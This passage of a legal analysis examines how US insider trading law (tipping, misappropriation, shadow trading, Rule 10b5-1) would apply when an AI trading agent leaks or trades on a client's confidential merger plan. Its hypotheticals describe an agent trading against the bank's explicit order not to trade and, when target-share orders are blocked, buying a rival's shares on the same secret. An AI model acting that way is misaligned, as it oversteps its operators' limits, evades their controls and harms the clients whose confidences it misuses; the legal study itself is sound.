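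The fund's $260,000 profit does not by itself count as a personal benefit to the tipper. Dirks also stood to gain from his tips, because one investment firm had promised him about $25,000 in commissions, but the Court looked at what his informants had received. The developer's fees are more likely to count. If the fund pays a flat subscription, the developer earns the same amount whether or not the bank's secrets leak, so it is hard to argue that the developer benefited from the leak. If the fund instead pays 20% of trading profits, the developer earns $52,000 from the leak. A prosecutor might also argue that leaked secrets make the agent look like a better trader and so attract customers, which resembles the reputational benefit in *Dirks*. The decisions concern human tippers, so a court would first have to accept that a company can benefit "personally" through its fees.

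An exchange of favors would be easier to prove. If the bank's agent mentions the merger while negotiating with the fund's agent, and the fund's agent responds by sending the bank more of the fund's brokerage business, the bank has received something of value for the information, even though no employee on either side proposed the bargain. This would probably satisfy the benefit requirement. Under *Obus*, the government would still need to prove that someone at the bank intended the disclosure or recklessly allowed it.

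The rule on gifts of inside information is harder to apply to software. In *Salman*, Maher Kara, who worked in Citigroup's healthcare investment banking group, gave his brother Michael information about coming mergers. When Michael once asked for a favor, Maher offered him money, and Michael asked for information instead. Michael passed the tips to Bassam Salman, Maher's brother-in-law, who made more than $1.5 million. Salman argued that a tipper must receive something of tangible value. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because giving inside information to a relative who trades on it is much like making the trade oneself and giving the relative the profits. A bank has no relatives, and the bank and the fund in variant B did not know that they shared a supplier.

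The Second Circuit has read the gift rule more broadly. Davis describes *United States v. Martoma*, in which a hedge fund manager paid doctors for the results of a drug trial. The court's first opinion would have found a benefit whenever the tipper expected the recipient to trade. The court withdrew that opinion and ruled that an intention to benefit the recipient is enough, even if the two are strangers. On this view, an insider who gives a taxi driver a stock tip so that the driver can make money has broken the law. Judge Pooler dissented, arguing that this makes the benefit test pointless, and Davis agrees that it contradicts *Dirks*.

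Under *Martoma*, a bank employee who wanted to please the fund and deliberately let the agent use deal files would be liable even without receiving anything in return. The decision applies much less readily to a leak that no one chose to make. The intention that matters is the tipper's, and under current law the tipper has to be a person, even if an assistant trained to be helpful could be said to "intend" to benefit its user.

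A purely accidental disclosure therefore falls outside the test. The Court in *Dirks* recognized that officials may disclose information because they mistakenly believe it is already public. *Cady, Roberts* may have been such a case, since the SEC noted that Cowdin may have had reason to think the dividend news was already out when he called. If so, a court applying *Dirks* might find that he breached no duty and that Gintel therefore inherited none. Cowdin may have had something to gain, though, because Gintel's orders included 400 shares belonging to Cowdin's customers.

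The last requirement concerns the tippee. No one who worked for the fund had heard of the merger, and whether the agent's information counts as the fund's knowledge is a separate question. But suppose the fund's manager asks the agent why it chose the target's shares, and it replies that another customer's client is about to buy the company. The manager now has good reason to think the information is confidential, but that may not be enough to make him liable as a tippee. In *United States v. Newman* (2014), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions of two fund managers several steps removed from the insiders, partly because the government had not shown that they knew the insiders had received a benefit. *Salman* rejected *Newman*'s narrow view of gifts but left this knowledge requirement in place. If the leak was a bug that benefited nobody, the manager could apparently buy the shares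 without becoming liable as a tippee, although other rules might stop him.

### Doing without the benefit

Davis thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to make liability for tips depend on a benefit to the tipper. An insider who trades on a secret and loses money does the same wrong as one who profits, because the wrong is the trade itself. The Court treated the tipper's benefit as a substitute for the profit he would have made by trading himself. Davis argues that the Court should instead have treated the tippee's trade as a substitute for the trade the tipper could not lawfully make. Under that rule, the tipper would be liable if he passed on inside information and the recipient traded on it.

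Davis supports this with an example from the Restatement of Agency. The manager of a used-car lot demands a $1,000 kickback from a supplier, who refuses. The manager has breached his duty even though he gained nothing. But he was still trying to enrich himself, so the example is consistent with the main idea in *Dirks*, that the wrong lies in using a position of trust for personal ends. Davis has a stronger example in a chief executive who casually tells an acquaintance at a party about coming profits. As Davis reads *Dirks*, no one who trades on that tip is liable.

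The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the rule mainly because it feared that analysts, who question company officials for a living, would stop if any important answer could make them liable. Davis replies that the SEC has since dealt with such conversations in Regulation FD. A company that reveals material information to market professionals must now publish it, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. The regulation would apply to a company whose AI agent let slip the company's earnings to an analyst. But Regulation FD requires publication without making the analyst guilty of fraud, so it does not remove the Court's worry that a broader rule could make analysts liable.

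Dropping the personal-benefit requirement would help the government in some cases involving AI agents. Without having to trace a fee or a favor, it could charge a bank that knowingly let its agent share deal files with the fund. It would still have to prove that a person with a duty disclosed the information at least recklessly, which it could not do if the agent shared the files only because of an unnoticed fault in its memory.

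Prosecutors have already tried to avoid the benefit requirement by using a different statute. Section 1348 of Title 18, passed in 2002, makes it a crime to knowingly carry out a scheme to defraud in connection with the securities of a public company. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, a consultant obtained confidential plans for Medicare payment rates from a government employee and passed them to a hedge fund, which traded on them. The judge told the jury to look for a personal benefit when considering securities fraud under the Exchange Act, but not when considering Section 1348. The jury acquitted the defendants of the Exchange Act fraud and convicted on counts including Section 1348. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld those convictions, reasoning that the benefit test came from the purposes of the Exchange Act and did not apply to the newer law.

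The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2021 and told the Second Circuit to reconsider in light of a decision limiting what counts as property in fraud cases. In 2022 the appeals court threw out the Section 1348 convictions because a government agency's regulatory plans are not its property. It did not settle whether Section 1348 requires a benefit, though two of the three judges remarked that it would be odd for the same tip to require a benefit under one statute but not the other. Prosecutors can still argue that Section 1348 requires no benefit, but they can no longer cite the 2019 opinion as binding.

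The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is its property, so the property ruling would not protect anyone who misused the merger plan. A bank employee who knowingly had the agent trade for the fund on the bidder's plan could therefore face a charge under Section 1348 even if no one could show what he gained. In variant B no one devised a scheme, so prosecutors would have no one to charge even if the courts adopted the 2019 view.

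## Duty to the source of the information

The case against the bidder's bank has to rest on the bank's promise of confidentiality to the bidder. It therefore depends on the misappropriation theory, which treats secret trading on confidential information as a fraud on the source of that information. The government would have to show that someone deceived the bidder, even though no employee planned the trade.

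### How a trader deceives the source

The Supreme Court accepted the misappropriation theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm that Grand Metropolitan hired in July 1988 for a possible tender offer for Pillsbury. He did no work on the matter. In August he began buying call options on Pillsbury stock, and he also bought shares at just under $39. Grand Metropolitan announced its offer in October, the stock rose to nearly $60, and O'Hagan sold everything for a profit of more than $4.3 million. A jury convicted him, but a federal appeals court reversed, holding that fraud under Section 10(b) requires a breach of duty to the other party to the trade, or at most to other investors.

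The Supreme Court disagreed. In its opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Insider Trading*, the Court noted that Section 10(b) prohibits deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security but does not specify whom the trader must deceive. O'Hagan deceived his partners and their client. He owed them loyalty and confidentiality, but he pretended to be loyal while using the client's plan to make trading profits. The Court called this "feigning fidelity" to the source of the information.

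The Court also held that the trader commits the fraud when he uses the information to buy or sell without telling the source, not when he learns it. So if a bidder has an AI agent read the merger plan to help prepare the offer, any fraud begins only with an order for the target's shares.

The Court added that it would make "scant sense" to punish a lawyer whose firm represents the target but not one whose firm represents the bidder. The same reasoning applies to investment banks, so the government can pursue the bidder's bank as well as the target's.

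The theory has a large exception, which the government's lawyer conceded at oral argument. Under the common law, a trustee needs consent to use property that belongs to someone else, but he can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what he is doing. The Court agreed that a fiduciary who tells the source he plans to trade on its information does not violate Section 10(b), although he may still be liable under state law for disloyalty. It added in a footnote that a trader who owes duties to both a law firm and its client, and tells only one of them, may still be liable under Section 10(b).

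Gubler (2020) points out that, strangely, a thief with no relationship to a company can steal its secrets and trade on them without committing insider trading. The company's lawyer commits it if he trades on the same secrets, unless he first tells the company that he plans to trade.

### Confidential information as property

*O'Hagan* built on an earlier case about a newspaper. R. Foster Winans co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that moved the prices of the stocks it discussed, and the *Journal* treated each column as confidential until publication. Winans told two stockbrokers in advance what would appear and when. They traded on the information and shared the profits with him.

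In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court split evenly on the securities fraud convictions, which left them in place without setting a precedent. It unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions because the *Journal* had a property right in keeping the columns confidential and using them exclusively before publication. The Court thought it irrelevant that the scheme might not have cost the paper any money or delayed a column, because Winans had still taken away that exclusivity. Winans argued that he had only broken a workplace rule. The Court answered that he had pretended to protect the information while exploiting it, and compared this to embezzlement.

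The bidder in the example would therefore not have to prove a loss. Suppose the fund's order was too small to move the target's price, and the merger closed at $50. The bidder would have paid what it expected, but someone else would have used its plan without permission.

Justice Thomas, dissenting in part in *O'Hagan*, noted that a person who embezzles cash and buys shares with it does not commit securities fraud, and asked why stealing information should be different. The majority replied that money can buy almost anything, whereas this kind of information ordinarily gets its value from trading. The misappropriation theory does not cover misuse of information unconnected to securities trading. If the bank's agent had used the merger plan to get the fund a better price on an office building near the target's headquarters, the bidder might have a claim against the bank, but not one for securities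 fraud.

### Three relationships in Rule 10b5-2

A law partner plainly owes his firm and its clients a duty. To deal with less obvious relationships, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-2 in 2000. According to the text in eCFR's *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, a duty of trust or confidence exists, "among others", in these circumstances:

1. A person agrees to keep information in confidence.
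2. Two people have a history, pattern or practice of sharing confidences, so that the recipient knows or reasonably should know that the other expects secrecy.
3. A person gets the information from a spouse, parent, child or sibling. He can escape the duty by showing that he neither knew nor reasonably should have known that the relative expected secrecy.

Companies can make agreements, so a bank or a software developer can owe the duty under the rule even though its software cannot. The rule does not require the agreement to be part of a fiduciary relationship.

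A history of sharing confidences might matter where the contract doesn't address confidentiality. For example, a bank may have sent deal files to the same hosted AI service for years, and the developer may know that the bank expects secrecy. But courts have been reluctant to find unwritten duties between businesses. The Managed Funds Association (2025), which represents hedge funds and other investment managers, argued in a court brief that in commercial dealings such duties have generally arisen only from fiduciary relationships or ones much like them. It cited *United States v. Chow* (2021), in which the Second Circuit found the duty in a written agreement between parties otherwise at arm's length.

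The family rule is irrelevant to the bank, but it could apply to users of general AI assistants. Suppose a married couple shares one assistant. The wife asks it to summarize papers about a merger she is working on, and a week later it suggests the target's shares to her husband and explains why. The husband has arguably obtained the information from his wife, in which case a court applying the rule would presume that he owed her a duty. If the assistant gave no explanation, he could say he didn't know where the suggestion came from.

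### Is a promise of secrecy enough?

The SEC's case against Mark Cuban tested the rule on agreements. Cuban held a large minority stake in Mamma.com, a Canadian search engine company. Its chief executive told him about a planned PIPE, or private investment in public equity, in which a listed company sells shares privately to selected investors. Existing shareholders often dislike such sales, and the share price often falls. According to the Fifth Circuit's summary of the complaint, Cuban agreed to keep the news confidential and acknowledged that he could not trade on it, then sold his stake before the announcement.

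The district court dismissed the case in 2009. It read the complaint as alleging at most that Cuban promised to keep the information secret, not that he promised not to trade, and held that a promise of secrecy alone does not create a duty to disclose or abstain. There is some logic to this, because someone can sell shares on an exchange without revealing the secret. If he promised only silence, it is hard to say how he deceived the source. Cuban had argued for a stricter rule, under which even a clear agreement would create a duty only within a fiduciary relationship or one with all the hallmarks of a fiduciary relationship.

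On appeal the SEC argued that a promise to keep information confidential includes a promise not to trade on it. According to Hamilton (2010), in *SEC Fifth Circuit Brief in Insider Trading Case*, the commission also asked the court to defer to its rule under *Chevron*, the doctrine that made courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Fifth Circuit revived the case in 2010. According to Kramer Levin's *Securities Enforcement Alert*, the court found it plausible that Cuban and the chief executive had understood that Cuban was not to trade. It did not decide whether a confidentiality agreement alone is enough or whether Rule 10b5-2 is valid on this point. A jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

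The Supreme Court weakened the SEC's position in 2024 by overruling *Chevron*. The commission can still argue that Section 10(b) expressly gives it power to make rules against deceptive devices. But the Court said in *O'Hagan* that a rule under Section 10(b) cannot cover more than the statute does, so a judge would have to decide independently whether trading after a bare promise of secrecy deceives anyone.

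### What the bank promised in variant A

In variant A, the bank's promise to the bidder would normally appear in an engagement letter, the contract under which a client hires an adviser. These letters often state that the bank is not the client's fiduciary, so the government would rely heavily on the confidentiality clause.

If the clause allows the bank to use the plan only for the merger, the bank has promised not to trade on it, and the dispute in *Cuban* does not arise. If the clause only forbids disclosure, the bank could argue that buying 20,000 shares disclosed nothing. That argument is less convincing from the bank than from a shareholder who receives an unexpected phone call, because the bidder was paying the bank to work in its interest. The Managed Funds Association would answer that written terms override any unwritten duty. Much therefore depends on the clause's wording. Michael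 and colleagues note that a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) may prohibit using deal information for any financial benefit, and that joint-venture agreements and commercial data licenses can contain similar limits. An agent may therefore pick up restricted information that has nothing to do with a merger.

Deception is harder to establish than the promise. The bank broke its contract when its agent used the plan to trade for the fund, whatever anyone intended, and the bidder could sue for that. But the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *O'Hagan* that Section 10(b) does not ban every breach of duty. Someone must have pretended to be loyal, and that cannot be the agent if the law treats it as a tool.

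The bank's own conduct might supply the deception. Suppose the employees who gave the agent access to both the deal files and the fund's account knew that it could use the files to trade for the fund, and the bank kept assuring the bidder that its plan was safe. That assurance was false before the agent placed any order. This is close to *Carpenter*, where Winans's promise to protect the columns was a sham. If instead the bank had tested the agent and honestly but wrongly believed that it kept the files separate from its trading, nobody was pretending, and the bidder has only its contract claim. Between these two cases, the result depends on what the employees knew or recklessly ignored.

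In variant C, the explicit order not to trade helps the bank on this point. It is evidence that the bank meant to keep its promise to the bidder, though the order is not itself a promise.

### Two promises in variant B

In variant B, where the bank and the fund share only a developer, the bank promised the bidder confidentiality in the engagement letter, and the developer presumably promised the bank confidentiality in a software license or service contract. Under a literal reading of Rule 10b5-2, the developer's promise alone gives it a duty to the bank. The developer might also owe a duty to the bidder. The government's theory treated O'Hagan as owing a duty to Grand Metropolitan, his firm's client, as well as to the firm, though he never worked for Grand Metropolitan himself.

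Under Cuban's stricter rule, the developer would owe no duty, because a company that rents out software at arm's length is not its customer's fiduciary. The license could also remove the duty if it lets the developer use customers' data to improve its service for everyone, since the developer may then have done only what the bank allowed. In that case the bank would have a problem of its own, because it would have given the bidder's plan to a company that never promised to protect it.

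A developer that promises each customer an agent with an empty memory, while knowing that memories carry over between customers, has lied to the bank. The government would not need to rely on the developer's silence to prove deception, but it would still have to connect the lie to a trade, and the developer did not buy the shares.

The fund bought the shares, but it had promised nothing to the bidder or the bank, and its manager had never heard of the merger, so the fund on its own did not misappropriate anything. In variant A, the bank made the promise and its agent placed the order. In variant B, one company made the promise and another bought the shares, so the government would have to rely on tipping law or show that the developer itself traded "indirectly" through the fund.

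### Can the bank cure the problem by disclosing it?

A bank would probably gain little protection from misappropriation liability by adding "Our AI systems serve other clients, including investment funds" to its engagement letters. Disclosure to the source defeats the misappropriation theory, but the exception in *O'Hagan* covers a fiduciary who reveals that he plans to trade on the source's information. A client who reads the bank's sentence learns only that the bank has other clients, which it already knew, and will assume that the bank keeps their files apart.

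A franker notice would say that the agent keeps what it learns from each client and may use it when trading for others. A bidder that signed after reading this would struggle to claim that the bank had deceived it. Gubler suggests that a trader might escape liability even by disclosing circumstantial evidence of his breach, so a somewhat vaguer notice could also be enough. But few bidders would hire an adviser that told them this.

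The timing of a disclosure may matter too. In 2006 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, considered the case of a woman who told her husband she was going to pass bad news about his company to her brother. Her husband asked her not to, but she did, as she had already arranged with her brother, who sold his stock on the next trading day. The defendants argued that her warning to her husband had removed the deception. The court let the SEC's case proceed because she had obtained the news by letting her husband believe she would keep it secret. A bank that sends the franker notice only after it has received the merger plan would face the same objection.

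The bank also has to tell the right party. If the developer in variant B discloses its practices only to the bank, the bidder still doesn't know about them, and *O'Hagan*'s footnote suggests that someone who owes duties to both must tell both. Even disclosure to the bidder would not protect the bank in a tender offer, because Rule 14e-3 does not require deception of the source.

### Trading in another company's shares

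O'Hagan bought shares in the company that his firm's client wanted to buy, so the secret was about the shares he traded. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, the commission went further and pursued a trade in a company that had no part in the deal. Matthew Panuwat was a senior director of business development at Medivation, a drug company. In 2016, within minutes of learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he bought call options on Incyte, another midsized drug company. He did not trade Medivation stock. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, Medivation's shares rose 20% when the deal was announced and Incyte's rose 8%. Panuwat's options doubled in value, and he made more than $100,000.

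Shadow trading means using confidential information about one company to trade the securities of another that is economically linked to it. The SEC sued over it in 2021.

One question in Panuwat's case was whether news about Medivation was material to Incyte. Panuwat argued that he had no inside information from or about Incyte. Rule 10b5-1 gave his argument some support because it describes trading on information "about that security or issuer", but it offers this as one example "among other things". Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* reports that Judge William Orrick held in 2022 that Section 10(b) covers "any security" and that the same information can be material to more than one company.

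The SEC then had to prove the link between the companies. Several large firms had wanted Medivation, few companies like it were left to buy, and losing bidders might turn to Incyte. The Managed Funds Association's brief lists analysts who wrote at the time that interest in Medivation made Incyte more attractive. An expert for the SEC also used statistical studies of past price movements to show that investors would have expected Incyte's stock to react.

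The other question was whether Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade Incyte securities. The company's insider trading policy barred employees from using its secrets to trade in the securities of "another publicly traded company", "including" significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Judge Orrick read the list as examples. He also told the jury that a duty can arise without a written agreement when an employer entrusts an employee with confidential information.

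On April 5, 2024, the jury found Panuwat liable after two hours (Loesch and Morrical, 2024, *Trader Found Liable Under Novel Theory of Insider Trading*). That September the judge denied him a new trial and fined him three times his profits, or about $321,000. The judge also permanently barred Panuwat from serving as an officer or director of a public company (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*).

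The SEC's enforcement director called the case "pure insider trading". That description seems fair if the policy covered Incyte, because Panuwat secretly used his employer's information for himself. Critics object to making federal fraud depend on the wording of company policies, which vary widely. The Regulatory Review cites J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence, who warn that the theory discourages insiders from trading any securities in their own industry and so makes prices less accurate.

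### The Ninth Circuit argument

Panuwat appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on June 11, 2026. He no longer disputed materiality. He argued that the list in the policy was complete, and that Incyte was not a competitor because it made different drugs for different cancers. He also argued that a written policy overrides any general duty an employee owes, and that the jury instructions let jurors find a duty merely because Medivation had entrusted him with information. He asked the court to rule for him outright or order a new trial.

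Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes judges who were skeptical of different sides. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing", and asked whether Panuwat had raised the point about written policies too late. She also thought that any evidence that the two companies competed could save the verdict even if one instruction was wrong. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and its case "very fuzzy". When he pressed its lawyer on whether a general duty could forbid a trade that a written policy allowed, the lawyer replied that the court did not need to decide this. VanDyke said that if the instructions had let the jury reach its verdict on a legally incorrect basis, the case would have to go back for a new trial.

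The court does not appear to have ruled in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, and Law360's page for the case listed nothing after the June argument as of the end of July 2026. If the court decides that written terms control, the exact wording of engagement letters and data licenses would be decisive. If it accepts a duty based on entrustment alone, firms could face liability for trades that their contracts do not mention. The Managed Funds Association, whose brief supported neither side, asked the court not to extend such a duty to businesses that deal at arm's length.

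### Why AI agents will find related securities

Panuwat needed years of experience in the drug industry to see that Incyte's stock would rise. An AI agent can compare the past price movements of thousands of securities in minutes, and searching for those that move together is ordinary research.

Suppose the bank blocks all orders in the target's shares. The agent still has the merger plan in its memory and the goal of earning a return for the fund. It buys 35,000 shares of the target's closest rival at $20, again for $700,000. If the rival rises 8% on the news, as Incyte did, the fund makes $56,000. This trade can happen even if the block works as designed and nobody at the bank thinks of the rival. Michael and colleagues advise firms not to assume that the risk is limited to trades in the company that supplied the information, though they acknowledge that the current SEC may be less interested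 in shadow trading.

The agent's records could help the government. In *Panuwat*, the SEC needed an expert to reconstruct, years later, why Medivation's news mattered to Incyte. An agent that ranked fifty securities by how much each should rise after the merger has already done that analysis, and its log would also record that the ranking led to the purchase.

But a link that an agent discovers is not automatically material. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor in the rival would consider the news important. The Managed Funds Association objects to phrases such as "market connection" because two companies can be linked even when news about one matters little to the other's shareholders. An agent might find that a packaging supplier's shares rise by a fraction of 1% after mergers like this one. That could be worth trading on at scale but too slight for an ordinary shareholder to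 care about. The government's case would be strongest for the obvious rival and would weaken as the agent moved to more remote companies, even if the agent's total profit stayed the same.

### Event contracts

The agent could also use the bidder's secret to make money on prediction markets, where event contracts usually pay $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract on whether the bidder will announce a takeover this year costs 10 cents, the agent could buy 10,000 contracts for $1,000 and collect $10,000 after the announcement.

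The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) claims authority over most event contracts traded in the United States. Its Rule 180.1 copies much of Rule 10b-5 but applies to swaps, futures and sales of commodities. A person violates it only by acting intentionally or recklessly. When the commission adopted the rule in 2011, it said it would look to court decisions under Rule 10b-5 for guidance.

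The CFTC mainly borrowed the misappropriation theory. A commodity such as wheat has no shareholders to whom an insider could owe a duty, and commodity markets exist partly so that producers can trade on what they know about their own business. Rule 180.1 therefore imposes no general duty to disclose nonpublic information. An oil company may trade on its own production figures, but an employee who secretly trades on them for himself may violate the rule. The CFTC's first insider trading case under the rule, in 2015, involved a gasoline trader who had used his employer's confidential trading information to trade in his personal accounts.

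For the bank's agent, the duty analysis would be much the same as for shares, because liability would still require that someone deceived the bidder. Materiality would be easier to prove than in *Panuwat*, because the secret plan bears directly on whether the contract pays. The government might have to settle which agency has jurisdiction, since some contracts on events at a single company may be security-based swaps, which fall under the SEC and Rule 10b-5.

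A 2026 insider trading case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee, involves prediction markets. In Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, lawyers at Akin expect the case to help clarify how far the Commodity Exchange Act reaches trading abroad. The same question would arise if the bank's agent bought its 10,000 contracts on a foreign platform.

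## Awareness and intent when no human saw the information

Even if the government proves that the bank owed the bidder a duty of confidence, it must still prove that the bank bought the target's shares "on the basis of" the merger plan, and that someone intended to deceive the bidder or was reckless about doing so. Courts developed both requirements in cases about people who had read or heard a secret before they traded. In the bank example, software read the plan and placed the order, and perhaps nobody who managed the fund's money had heard of the merger.

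### Possessing a secret and using it

Since the 1990s, federal appeals courts have disagreed about what "on the basis of" means. Some think it is enough that the trader knew the secret when he traded, a standard called knowing possession. Others require use, meaning that the secret must have helped cause the trade.

The argument for a knowing possession standard comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993). Victor Teicher was an arbitrageur, a trader who specializes in the shares of takeover targets. Michael David, an associate at the law firm Paul Weiss, passed on clients' takeover plans. On February 21, 1986, David told Teicher that Dominion Textile would bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher ordered 20,000 Avondale shares that day but could buy only 3,500. He bought more the next week and made about $37,000 when the bid became public. At his trial, the judge told the jurors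 they could convict without finding that the tips had caused the trades. Teicher objected that this would allow a conviction even if he had traded only on public information.

The appeals court thought the judge was probably right. It reasoned that information, unlike a loaded weapon, "can not lay idle in the human brain". Someone who knows a secret may change the size of a planned purchase, or go ahead with it when the public news suggests he should not. The court also thought that a causation requirement would make illegal trades hard to tell from legitimate ones. It did not decide the question, because it found that any error was harmless. No reasonable jury could believe that an arbitrageur whose job was to collect tips had ignored the ones he knew to be material.

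In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit called the question difficult and close but chose the use standard. Pegram, a director of Comptronix, had sold shares after learning nonpublic information at a board meeting in September 1989. He had strong evidence that he had planned before the meeting to sell 20,000 shares. The court reasoned that Section 10(b) prohibits fraud, and an insider who carries out an earlier plan may not be defrauding anyone. But because only the trader knows his motives, the court held that trading while in possession of inside information creates a strong inference of use, which the trader can rebut with evidence. Pegram's plan did not end the case, because a jury might still find that the board's news had hastened his sale or changed the price he would accept.

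The Ninth Circuit also required proof of use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), a criminal case about an employee who sold his company's stock, and bet against it, after learning that revenue would fall short. The court reasoned that people trading with an insider are at no disadvantage if he does not use what he knows. It could not adopt the inference from *Adler*, because the Constitution forbids a presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion to a criminal defendant. But it thought prosecutors could prove use with circumstantial evidence, such as a first-time investor putting a large sum into speculative options the day after he learns material nonpublic information.

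The argument that information cannot lie idle in a human brain does not apply neatly to software. The bank's agent may have the bidder's papers in a store of 100,000 documents and never retrieve them while it manages the fund's account. The system's logs could then show that the papers lay idle. Once the agent has loaded the merger plan into the text it is working from, the comparison with a brain fits better, because the plan can affect the agent's later choices in ways that no log records.

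An expert can also test whether the merger plan caused the agent's trades, which is impossible with a human trader. If the bank has kept the agent's settings, files and market data, the expert can rerun the decision without the plan. If the agent still buys about 20,000 shares of the target, it probably did not need the plan. If it no longer buys them, the government has better proof of use than it had in *Adler* or *Smith*. The expert would have to repeat the test many times, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

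### The SEC's awareness standard

*Adler* suggested that the SEC could write a rule if the use standard made enforcement too difficult, and in 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1. Under paragraph (b), a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the person making it was aware of the information at the time. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2014, defends this standard as common sense, on the ground that a trader who is aware of inside information inevitably uses it.

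The brief answered an appeal by Douglas Whitman, a hedge fund manager. In July 2007 a neighbor told him that Google's earnings would disappoint. The next day he bought more than 2,700 put options, which gain value when a stock falls. It was his first trade in Google securities in more than two years, and he made nearly $600,000. The trial judge told the jury that the information had to be at least a factor in his decisions. Whitman wanted the judge to say "a significant factor". The Second Circuit held that knowing possession was enough, so the instruction had favored him more than the law required.

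The government's position in 2014 depended heavily on *Chevron* deference. The Second Circuit had deferred to Rule 10b5-1 in 2008, and the Department of Justice argued that the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits would also have to reconsider *Smith* and *Adler* because neither court had found the statute unambiguous. That argument lost its basis when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Both courts have already said which reading of Section 10(b) they prefer.

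Even while *Chevron* was in force, courts applied the rule unevenly. Axelrod and Engelmyer's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* points to two cases. In *United States v. Anderson* (2008), the Eighth Circuit required proof that the defendant actually used the information. In *Fried v. Stiefel Laboratories* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit cited *Adler* and ignored the rule. *Anderson* is weak evidence against the rule, since the trades took place before it came into force and the government had not challenged the use standard. The events in *Fried* took place in 2009, after the rule took effect, but the main dispute was whether Rule 10b-5(b) covers a mere failure to disclose.

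Some objections to the awareness standard do not depend on *Loper Bright*. Horwich (2024), whose earlier work *Adler* cited in support of the use standard, criticizes Rule 10b5-1 for not distinguishing classical from misappropriation cases, or civil from criminal claims. The difference between the theories matters to the bank because, under *O'Hagan*, the fraud on the source happens when the trader secretly uses the source's information to trade. It is hard to see how a bank deceives the bidder by making a purchase that the bidder's plan did not influence.

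When the Supreme Court declined to hear Whitman's case, Justice Scalia questioned in *Whitman v. United States* (2014) whether courts should defer to an agency's reading of a statute that prosecutors also enforce. Courts traditionally read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, a principle called lenity, and he warned that deference would replace it with "a doctrine of severity".

In July 2025 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that *Loper Bright* had not undermined the SEC's insider trading rules, according to Santoni (2025), in *Court Says Insider Trading Rules Unscathed By Loper Bright*. In *Criminalizing Insider Trading*, lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a group that litigates against the power of federal agencies, object that the district court in *U.S. v. Sacanell* (2025) relied on precedents from the *Chevron* era. They expect lenity and due process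 to matter more on appeal. For now, courts in New York and Atlanta could apply different standards to the same purchase by the bank's agent.

### When no individual decides

The test under Rule 10b5-1 is whether the person who made the trade was aware of the information. In the bank example, that person is the bank or the fund. Agency law determines whether a company knows what its employees know. But paragraph (c) of the rule gives traders two defenses, and both are written as if a human makes the decisions.

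The first defense protects someone who committed to a trade, through a contract, an instruction or a written plan, before becoming aware of the information. The plan may leave the amount, price and date of each trade to a computer program. Suppose the fund put the agent in charge of its account in January and the bidder's papers reached the agent in March. The fund would have a poor argument that it had adopted a program before anyone knew of the merger, because the defense protects decisions that inside information can no longer change, and an agent that revises its orders as it reads new documents has not fixed its trades in advance.

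The rule also lets a trading plan leave decisions to another person, such as a broker, if that person is unaware of the information when making those decisions. An AI agent is not a person, so this condition, read literally, would not apply to an agent that had read the merger plan. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would let a plan rely on an informed program but not on an informed broker.

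Adopting a trading plan does not guarantee protection from an insider trading conviction. The Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025) describes the appeal of Terren Peizer, a former health care executive convicted in the first prosecution of its kind under the rule. He argued that the jury had not received key instructions on intent.

In a large bank, somebody nearly always knows a secret about a company whose shares another department trades. Under paragraph (c)(2), a firm can avoid liability by proving that "the individual making the investment decision" on its behalf was unaware of the information. It must also prove that it had reasonable policies, given the nature of its business, to ensure that the individuals who make such decisions would not trade illegally. The policies may restrict trading in the affected securities or keep the information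 away from the people who trade.

This defense is available only to a "person other than a natural person", so the bank and the fund can use it, but a retail customer whose own agent trades for him cannot.

The word "individual" ordinarily means a human being, and the Supreme Court read it that way in another statute in 2012. If no human being decided to buy the target's shares, a court could read paragraph (c)(2) in several ways:

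- **The defense fails.** The firm has the burden of proof and cannot name an unaware individual who made the decision. On this reading, a firm loses the defense whenever it lets software choose trades, however well it separates its departments.
- **The condition is met automatically.** No individual who made the decision was aware, because there was no such individual. A bank could then satisfy half of the defense by dismissing its traders.
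- **The individual is the nearest human.** This would be the manager who chose the agent, set its goal and gave it money to invest. If he knew nothing of the merger, the firm meets the first condition and the case depends on its policies.
- **The agent counts as the individual.** If the software had the merger plan, the defense fails.

The nearest-human reading fits the text best, because a manager who hands an account to an agent has made a kind of investment decision. It would also focus the case on the firm's policies, where a court can judge what people did. In variant A, the bank gave one agent both the deal files and the fund's account, and it would struggle to defend that as a reasonable way to keep secrets from whoever makes the trades. In variant C, the bank can point to its order not to trade, but it had no other safeguard to catch a purchase that violated the order.

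### An experiment with a forbidden tip

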